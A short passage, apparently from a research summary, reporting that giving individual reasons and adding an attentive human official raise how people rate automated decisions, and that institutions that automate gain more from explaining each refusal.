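Safeguards seem to help automated decisions at least as much as human ones. Giving individual reasons helped automated decisions more, and adding an attentive official raised ratings well above those for a computer alone. An institution that automates its decisions therefore has more to gain from explaining each refusal than one that leaves them to officials, although automating often makes it tempting to send everyone the same letter.
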